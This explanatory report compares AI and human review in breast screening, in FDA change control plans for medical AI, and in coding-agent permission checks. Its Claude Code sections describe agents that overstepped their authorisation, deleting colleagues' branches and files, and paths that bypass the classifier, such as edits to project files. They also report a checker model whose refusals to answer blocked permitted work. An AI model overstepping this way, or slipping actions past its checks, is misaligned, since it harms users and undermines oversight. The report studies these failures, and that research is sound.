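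When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. But in a real programme, a person would have to settle disagreements between the AI and the radiologist, and could miss a cancer by overruling the AI when it had correctly flagged a faint tumour. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) included this step, known as arbitration. The arbitration research used data from 50,000 women, according to ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study*. The AI led to slightly more arbitration, but the total workload still fell.

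The Google system also ran live at 12 sites, on 9,266 cases, without affecting anyone's care. Its scores were distributed differently there than in the old data, and the researchers concluded that the threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting. If the AI had already been the second reader, its miss rate or false-alarm rate would have shifted and stayed that way until someone noticed. Running the AI in parallel for a short period at each new site is an inexpensive way to catch this.

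Using AI as the only reader, even just for mammograms it scores as low-risk, would save much more work. MASAI gives a rough idea of how many cancers this would miss. In the first part of the trial, 30,464 examinations scored 1 to 7, and the radiologists found six cancers among them. Without a human reader, at least those six would have been missed, about 0.15 for every 1,000 women in the AI group. The Norwegian data give a wider range. Of the cancers that radiologists had found, 32 scored 1 to 7 with version 1.7 and only 10 did with version 2.1. One could still claim for both versions that 99.9% of their low-risk examinations were free of cancer, because cancer is so rare.

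A sole AI reader would also miss information not in the image. Among examinations that scored 1 to 9 in MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls were due to symptoms the women reported, such as a lump. A radiologist takes the symptom into account if the mammogram cannot safely be called normal. A programme that removed the radiologist would have to give this task to someone else, and a comparison of how well people and AI read images would not reveal this loss of information.

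### Where national programmes stand

Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider adopting AI-supported screening. In a Lancet news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said the results "potentially justify" using AI to ease radiologists' workload. Germany's programme required two independent readers when *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* appeared in 2025. Its workload was set to grow as guidelines extended screening to more age groups.

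Britain decided to run its own trial first. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to about 30 centres. The ISRCTN trial registry lists a planned 660,000 women and three arms: two human readers, an AI in place of the second reader, and AI triage. Each centre will use all three, switching at random from one clinic day to another. According to the University of Warwick, which helps to lead the trial, a person will read every image and people will settle disagreements. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the NHS will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current one. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate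 need for more radiologists.

EDITH's main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will also count interval cancers, which will take up to four more years of follow-up. If the arms are equal, a comparison of any two will include about 440,000 women, four times as many as MASAI and close to the number needed to show that two equally good methods are equivalent. However, the trial was designed to test five AI systems, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. If the women are split evenly among them, each system would read for about 44,000 women per arm, fewer than Transpara did in MASAI. EDITH may therefore show that AI in general can safely replace the second reader, but each product's interval cancer rate would remain about as uncertain as Transpara's is now.

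## Medical devices: approving changes to an AI in advance

The version of Transpara that MASAI tested was already out of date when the trial's main results appeared. Other medical AI can have the same problem, because suppliers retrain their models and hospitals replace their scanners, but the evidence of safety covers only one version working with one set of equipment.

FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If the device changes significantly, the manufacturer generally has to file a new submission. This process works for a hip implant, but it is slow for software that could improve every few months.

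FDA therefore lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer writes a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022. Under § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code, FDA can approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get an unsafe or ineffective device onto the market by promising to improve it later.

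### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It replaced an edition from December 2024 and kept the same three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should reach. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
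2. The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes acceptance criteria and a way to keep the test data from the developers.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The protocol matters most, because it commits the manufacturer to a test before the model that has to pass it exists.

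The manufacturer retests the model's behaviour instead of tracing a change through the design. The impact assessment therefore differs from the change-impact analysis that aircraft developers use, despite the similar name. FDA suggests a traceability table, but it links each planned change to the tests for it, not to parts of the model.

### Changes that need a new submission

A significant change outside the plan still needs a new submission, a point that Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, also make about the current edition. FDA illustrated the boundary in 2024 with hypothetical devices, including these three:

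| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary care | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Adding a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version for patients to use themselves |
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to cut false alarms while sensitivity stays within a margin | Claiming to predict a crisis before it begins |
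| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of truth |

In the intensive care example, the retrained model has a useful new ability to make predictions, but the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise it because the plan contained no test for predictions. In the ventilator example, the plan covered the change, but the manufacturer couldn't use the protocol's standard for the right answer. Under a different standard, the limits agreed in advance no longer mean the same thing.

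A plan also cannot change what the device is for, so an AI that FDA authorised to help a radiologist could not become the radiologist's replacement through a planned update. FDA will consider automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on how far the model can change by itself.

European law has a similar arrangement. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a provider can avoid a new assessment for changes it defined during the initial assessment, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

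### A new camera for an AI that screens moles

Suppose a company sells an AI that looks at photographs of moles and decides which ones a dermatologist needs to see. The company's plan lets it retrain the model for new cameras above a minimum resolution. When such a camera comes out, the company follows the protocol.

1. It photographs patients with both the old and the new camera. Some patients' photographs go into the training data. Others go into a locked test set, which the developers cannot open and which contains 1,000 melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and several thousand harmless moles.
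2. The developers retrain the model and freeze it.
3. A separate team runs the test. The original version judges the photographs from the old camera, and the retrained version judges the same moles photographed with the new one.
4. The team calculates the change in miss rate with its 95% confidence interval. The upper end must be below 2 percentage points overall, and below 5 points for each group of patients. False alarms have limits of their own.
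5. If the retrained version passes, the company releases it and tells users what has changed. If it fails, the company records the failure and keeps the old version.

The table shows a possible result, in which the two versions disagree on 61 of the melanomas.

| Melanomas in the test set | Missed by original | Missed by retrained version | Change in miss rate, in points (95% interval) | Result |
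|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80 | 75 | −0.5 (−2.0 to +1.0) | Pass |
| 500 on light skin | 40 | 30 | −2.0 (−4.1 to +0.1) | Pass |
| 300 on medium skin | 24 | 21 | −1.0 (−3.5 to +1.5) | Pass |
| 200 on dark skin | 16 | 24 | +4.0 (+0.1 to +7.9) | Fail |

Under the plan, the company has to keep the old version because the retrained one misses 50% more melanomas on dark skin. The retrained version misses five fewer melanomas overall, so a company that looked only at the first row would release it.

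The limit for each group is looser than the overall limit because the groups are small. With 200 melanomas and 16 disagreements, the interval would reach almost +4 even if both versions missed the same number. A stricter limit for patients with dark skin would require more photographs of their melanomas.

FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version after release. Missed melanomas take time to discover, so the company needs a trigger it can observe sooner. If the AI normally flags 12% of photographs, the rule might be to withdraw the update when the flagged share stays outside the range from 10% to 14% for a week. But the old version never passed a test on the new camera, so clinics that have already bought the camera would have to send all its photographs to a dermatologist until the company fixes the problem.

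### How small losses add up

Suppose the company updates its AI every year and compares each version only with the one before. The original misses 8% of melanomas, and the limit is again 2 points. If each update is really 1.5 points worse than the last, and the test sets are large enough to show that the loss is below 2 points, every update passes. After five updates the AI misses 15.5% of melanomas, nearly twice as many as the original.

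In general, if the original miss rate is *p* and the margin is *M*, a series of *n* updates can raise the miss rate to almost *p* + *nM* without failing a test. If the company compares every version with the original, the miss rate stays below *p* + *M* after any number of updates, apart from errors in the tests. In the example, the second update would fail because it is 3 points worse than the original.

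FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. The comparison with the latest version guards against losing earlier improvements. If updates had cut the share of melanomas missed from 8% to 4%, a new version that missed 9% could still pass the comparison with the original, even though it would miss more than twice as many melanomas as the latest version.

The law has a similar safeguard for new products. Most AI devices reach the US market because FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, only the version of that device from before any planned changes can serve as the predicate, so a rival cannot claim equivalence to a version that has drifted from the original.

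This safeguard has a gap. If FDA later clears a new submission for the changed device, the changed version can become a predicate. In reviewing that submission, FDA will look at the device's current performance, but it does not intend to re-examine whether the planned changes were adequate. A loss that the manufacturer's tests missed could then become part of the baseline for other products.

### When the model stays the same and its surroundings change

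An AI can also get worse without an update. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's AI needed a new threshold in live use even though its version had not changed.

The equipment is one likely cause of such shifts. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI on 22,673 examinations from three types of mammography machine in a single Swiss programme. They reported that its performance varied by machine type, and they calculated a separate best threshold for each. With only 130 cancers in the data, or about 43 per machine type if evenly spread, a measured sensitivity of 80% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The study is therefore better evidence that the type of machine affects performance than of how large the effect is.

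Even a modest shift in scores can cause a lot of harm. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve, the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve shifted 2.5 standard deviations higher, and the threshold flags 5% of healthy women. A scanner upgrade then moves every score by half a standard deviation.

| | Healthy women flagged | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 5% | 20% |
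| Scores move up | 13% | 9% |
| Scores move down | 1.6% | 36% |

Staff would soon notice if the AI began flagging more than twice as many healthy women. The downward shift is more dangerous because recalls fall, which looks like an improvement, and the extra missed cancers may not appear for a year or more.

A change control plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes to the device. A hospital's scanner upgrade doesn't change the AI, so it doesn't trigger the tests in the plan. FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices and mentions drifting data as a possible reason to retrain, but the manufacturer may not know about the upgrade. Rerunning the locked test set would not help either, because its images predate the upgrade.

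Hospitals may be better placed to notice. British screening services regularly take mammograms of a standard test object to check their equipment. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used these images to look for differences between systems that could affect an AI. A similar check after every upgrade could show a hospital that its images had changed, but the hospital would need images of actual cancers to find out whether the AI now missed more of them.

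Resetting the threshold is probably a significant change to the device too, so a manufacturer that wants to do it quickly should include it in the plan. FDA allows changes that differ between hospitals, provided the plan describes the local conditions that justify them.

### What retesting can miss

Nobody can trace the effects of retraining. Retesting is the best available replacement for tracing, but it finds only losses that show up in the test set. If the mole-screening company's test set contained no melanomas under fingernails, the retrained model could lose the ability to recognise them and still pass.

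Such gaps are hard to avoid. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography examinations in which one combination of scanner software versions accounted for 45.8% and several others for 2% to 3% each. A random test set of 1,000 examinations would contain only 20 to 30 from each of these rarer combinations, and few if any of those would show a cancer. The manufacturer therefore has to seek out more examinations from the rarer combinations.

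A locked test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the company tests 20 retrained versions, each worse than the original by exactly the permitted margin. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. The chance is lower than that because results on the same melanomas are partly linked, but the company could still release a version that passed by luck. FDA asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

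Replacing the test set with new cases solves this and keeps the set representative of current patients. But the company then has to run the original model on the new cases too, or it loses the fixed baseline. It should therefore keep a working copy of the original model for as long as it sells updates.

### How manufacturers use the plans

Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back.

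The researchers also looked for four elements in each plan: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. They found all four for 72% of the plans and a protocol for 83%. Since they worked from FDA's databases, the missing elements may exist in documents that FDA has not published. Even so, for about one plan in six, a hospital would struggle to learn what tests an update has to pass.

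One published example of the method is an update to Fibresolve, an AI that reads CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 if any of these is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on a locked set of 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

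Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and version 1 identified 34, a difference in sensitivity of 3.6 points (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1). The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points, so version 2 passed comfortably. It also did slightly better on patients without the disease, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

A 10-point margin is wide for a tool that detects only 41% of cases, because it would permit a new version to detect nearly a quarter fewer. If the plan had compared each version only with the one before, three updates that each lost 9 points would have brought sensitivity down to 14%. Fibresolve's plan prevents this by also requiring every version to have an overall sensitivity significantly above 30%.

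The protection for individual groups was weaker. The plan called for comparing groups of patients before release, but many groups were too small for a meaningful test, and the researchers describe those comparisons as exploratory. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well. Data from the same 300 patients had also supported version 1's authorisation. This is a minor weakness for a single update, but it will grow if IMVARIA tests later versions on them too.

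None of this evidence comes from patients after the update. In September 2025, FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in routine use, according to the Congressional Research Service. As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, so no manufacturer had updated one under an approved plan.

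## Coding agents: an AI classifier in place of user approval

Generative AI already works as a safety reviewer in programming, where the vendor can replace the model at any time. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, and some of these actions can do lasting damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists incidents at the company. Agents had deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

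The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, in which the agent shows the user a command and waits for approval before running it. The user's safety function is to stop actions that would do damage or go beyond what the user wanted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Users who found the prompts tiresome could switch them off, which removed the reviewer without replacing it.

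Auto mode gives the decision to a second AI model, the classifier. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to switching off the prompts. In August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. Auto mode at first only had to be better than no reviewer, but as the default it also has to match the user, which is usually harder.

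### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches".

1. The agent lists the branches and proposes a command that deletes several of them from the shared server.
2. Claude Code applies fixed rules. It allows the agent to read files and, with a few exceptions, to edit files in the project folder. Users can add rules that allow or forbid particular commands. None of these rules covers the deletion, so the command goes to the classifier.
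3. The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. It does not see the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands.
4. In the first stage, the classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err toward blocking. If it sees no problem, the command runs.
5. If the first stage flags the command, the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Here it should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.
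6. The agent learns that the classifier blocked the command, and either looks for a safer way or asks the user.

Hiding the agent's explanations prevents them from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision. Hiding command output keeps out instructions that an attacker may have planted in a web page or file. But the classifier sometimes lacks the information to determine what a command affects. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the job owner's name may appear only in output that the classifier never receives. Anthropic therefore has the classifier treat everything outside the project folder and its linked code servers as untrusted until an organisation lists its own systems.

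According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the user gets permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Like the railroads' fallback, this one is less likely to trigger the more often the classifier misses an action it should block.

### The figures from March 2026

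Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate (10,000 ordinary actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate (52 overreaching actions) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses. A 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

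The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set omits overreach that nobody noticed. The test could not show whether the classifier was better or worse than people, because in the refused cases the person had already caught the action.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

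These results are now mainly of historical interest. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and on Sonnet 5 by September, and Anthropic added many blocking rules in between.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared auto mode directly with people before making it the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

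The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
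| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester and the classifier judged the same commands, so the right analysis is a paired test, and McNemar's test is the standard one for yes-or-no results. It uses only the 806 commands on which they disagreed, because the 137 that both blocked and the 110 that both let through don't help to decide which reviewer is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 800 to 6 would practically never happen.

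The classifier's miss rate was 75.4 percentage points lower ((800 − 6) / 1,053), with a 95% confidence interval from about 73 to 78. The classifier would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin.

The table also shows the gain from keeping both reviewers. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, but 15% of those it blocked. The two reviewers therefore tended to miss the same commands, which made the testers even less useful as a backup than their overall rate of 13.6% suggests.

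The result for the classifier could be weaker if the vendor used only a few different commands, and Anthropic did not report how many it used. If it used 20 commands about 50 times each, the classifier's 116 misses might come from just two or three of them, and another set of 20 could give a noticeably different miss rate. The finding that the testers performed poorly would not be affected, because 1,053 different people took part.

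### Approval fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People who have approved dozens of harmless requests tend to stop reading new ones, which is known as approval fatigue. Part of the decline may instead be because testers who click quickly reach more prompts and so make up more of the late-session results. Anthropic did not report whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command.

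Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. By itself this is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, a more telling figure that suggests they do read and disagree when a request is worth their attention.

Developers' accounts also point to fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. These are self-reports, so the true level of care is probably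 lower.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's finished code, which is a separate check. Developers of safety-critical systems were less careful than others with six of the seven types of action.

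Even an attentive user may not be able to tell from an approval prompt whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

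### How far the result applies to real users

The testers were not working on their own projects. People whose own files are at risk have more reason to read a prompt, and they know which files matter. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. If people do behave as they reported, users would catch more than 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands in their own work.

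In an independent experiment, human reviewers performed much better than in Anthropic's study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action blocked 142 of 238 overreaching actions, or about 60%. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically and blocked about 54% of the overreaching ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment shows no sign of the very large advantage the classifier had in Anthropic's study.

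Yan's participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 requests, too few to cause much fatigue, and more than a third of these were overreaching, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Daily use is closer to Anthropic's design, because users see many prompts and few are dangerous. Real users' performance is probably between 13.6% and 60%, but the two studies don't provide enough evidence for a more precise estimate.

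The human baseline also affects how much protection the user adds. If users caught 60% of the commands that the classifier missed, keeping both reviewers would raise the blocked share from 89% to about 96%, rather than to 89.6%.

Anthropic's choice of clearly dangerous commands also favoured the classifier. A model that has learned thousands of destructive commands will recognise most of them, however tired the user is. The study did not include commands that are harmful only in a particular situation, which are harder to recognise. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

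Anthropic develops and sells the agent, and it also ran the study. It says auto mode makes models built for long tasks more practical to use. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but Anthropic was free to choose the commands, the testers and the measure. It published no false-alarm rate from this comparison for either reviewer.

Finally, users do more than answer prompts. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task. Auto mode's main attraction is that users can leave the agent running for hours, but those who do will stop watching its output as well as approving its actions. A comparison based on a single prompt cannot measure the loss of that monitoring.

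### Production sessions and adversarial tests

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison draws on real users and projects, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions than manual approval (72 compared with 63), despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates.

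Users had also chosen their own mode. People who handle production systems may have kept manual approval because Anthropic recommended it for high-stakes work, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm whichever reviewer they used. A model also graded both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response to Apollo Research's findings, and its miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions. But only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so nearly all of that protection came from the agent rather than the classifier.

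### Rules that nobody had stated

Many harmful actions look ordinary, such as deleting a branch that belongs to a colleague rather than to the user. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on such cases in spring 2026. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, clean up stored files or delete branches. Many requests were deliberately vague about which items the agent could act on, but a reference list specified the correct answer for each request.

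Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. One reason was that edits to files in the project folder, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something, never reach the classifier. For instance, when the usual command for deleting a stored item was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the item instead.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did examine. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Because it blocked about three in ten of each kind, its verdicts on these tasks were no better than chance. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tests used very different actions. Neither 70.3% nor 17% is the miss rate in everyday use.

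In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*).

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
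| Tasks that ended with out-of-scope changes | 13 of 128 | 54 of 128 | 24 of 128 |

Each checker judged only the actions its own agent proposed, so the miss rates don't rank the checkers fairly. The last row comes closest to an escape rate. Claude Code did best in that row partly because its agent proposed the fewest out-of-scope actions.

Yang and colleagues then looked at why the checkers failed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of earlier commands. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets. Under the reference answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

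The classifier never received the rule it failed to enforce, but a careful reviewer who doesn't know whose files these are can stop and ask. Anthropic designed its classifier to do roughly this, by treating whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. Its March account gives the example of an agent that guessed which job the user wanted to cancel, which the classifier was supposed to block. Many of these approvals were therefore errors by Anthropic's own standard.

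Stating the rules in the request greatly reduced errors. Yang and colleagues added one statement to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user and to a particular component, and then resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product, and false alarms dropped to 2% or 3%. Even with the rules stated, Codex correctly classified 76 of its 84 actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of those 76, nearly always on the grounds that the effects were limited or reversible.

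The rules also changed what the agents did. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the statements added, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, so most of the protection came before any review. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) similarly found that agents overstep when they receive harmless but incomplete instructions.

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured whether users would have known and applied the unstated rules. There is good reason to expect that they would, because a user usually knows which files are theirs and which service their colleagues depend on, even if they didn't think to mention it. When asked to approve deleting a colleague's files, the user can compare the command with everything they know about the project. The classifier has only what somebody wrote down, so replacing the user could remove the only reviewer who knew the rule.

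On the other hand, the user has to notice that a command is out of scope. A prompt that shows only a job number gives the user no more information about the job's owner than it gives the classifier, and someone who has just approved 50 commands may not read it at all. Anthropic's study can't show whether users or the classifier would catch more out-of-scope commands, because its testers had no projects of their own and the commands were dangerous under any rules. A suitable experiment would have developers work on their own code, record in advance what the agent may touch, and count how many out-of-scope commands the developers and the classifier each approve.

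Until somebody runs that experiment, the safest course is to write the rules down, but this is difficult. Yang and colleagues had complete statements because they took them from the reference answers, which users don't have. Yan asked 35 people to set standing rules, and they chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later asked, they usually approved the overreaching action.

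Claude Code's classifier respects limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must always hold.

### When a stronger model refused to answer

When Yang and colleagues sent each product's recorded requests to a stronger model from the same company, only Claude Code's checker seemed to improve, with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Sonnet 5. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35.

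| Claude Code's checker | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Authorised actions blocked | 23 of 224 | 134 of 224 |

(Sonnet 5's count differs from the 13 in the earlier table because the researchers ran the check again. In a third run it missed 16 of the same 24 actions, so its verdicts varied considerably.)

The swap reduced the miss rate from 42% to 4%, but the whole reduction came from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so every action the first stage flagged was blocked. The first stage deliberately flags too much because the second is expected to clear most of the false alarms. Without verdicts from the second stage, the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 60%.

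Blocking by default is sensible when a safety device fails, but reading the lower miss rate as better judgement would be a mistake. A company could avoid this mistake by setting limits on both error rates before the swap, as in the mole-screening company's plan, and by counting failed reviews separately from decisions.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, did count these failures separately and found that they can be common. One model, when asked for a structured review, gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of 160 requests, and each failure blocked the operation just as a refusal would. Adding a second reviewer that could veto the first removed one wrong approval and blocked 171 legitimate requests.

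In Claude Code, users might struggle to tell that the classifier had stopped giving verdicts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software does not notify the user when a safety check outside auto mode refuses the classifier's request. The resulting denials also don't count toward the limit, three in a row or 20 in total, that triggers a return to manual prompts. The user would see only an agent that kept failing at permitted tasks. Jing and colleagues warn that people frustrated by false denials may disable the guardrail or grant the agent broader permissions.

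## Software teams: AI review of code in place of colleagues

Unlike a permission prompt, which covers a single command, code review covers a finished change. In most software teams, a programmer submits changes as a pull request, a set of edits that the team merges into the main code only after a colleague has read and approved it. Language models now do part of this reading, and in some companies they read more of the changes than people do.

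Code review has purposes besides finding defects and security holes. A colleague who reads a change learns how that part of the code works, so more than one person can repair it later. Approval also records who accepted the change, so somebody can answer for it if it causes harm. Even if an AI found every bug, the team would still need another way to preserve shared knowledge and accountability.

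### The argument for ending mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review of routine changes. Review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and a change often waits more than a day for a response. According to Microsoft research cited in the paper, reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors, so teams would lose less protection than they suppose.

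Monperrus thinks that AI-written code makes human review even less effective. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle error that nobody would spot by reading, and it writes them faster than colleagues can read. Reviewers then approve the code because it looks right and passes the tests. Requiring their approval delays changes without properly checking them. An agent could instead read the whole project and run the tests for every change without getting tired. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

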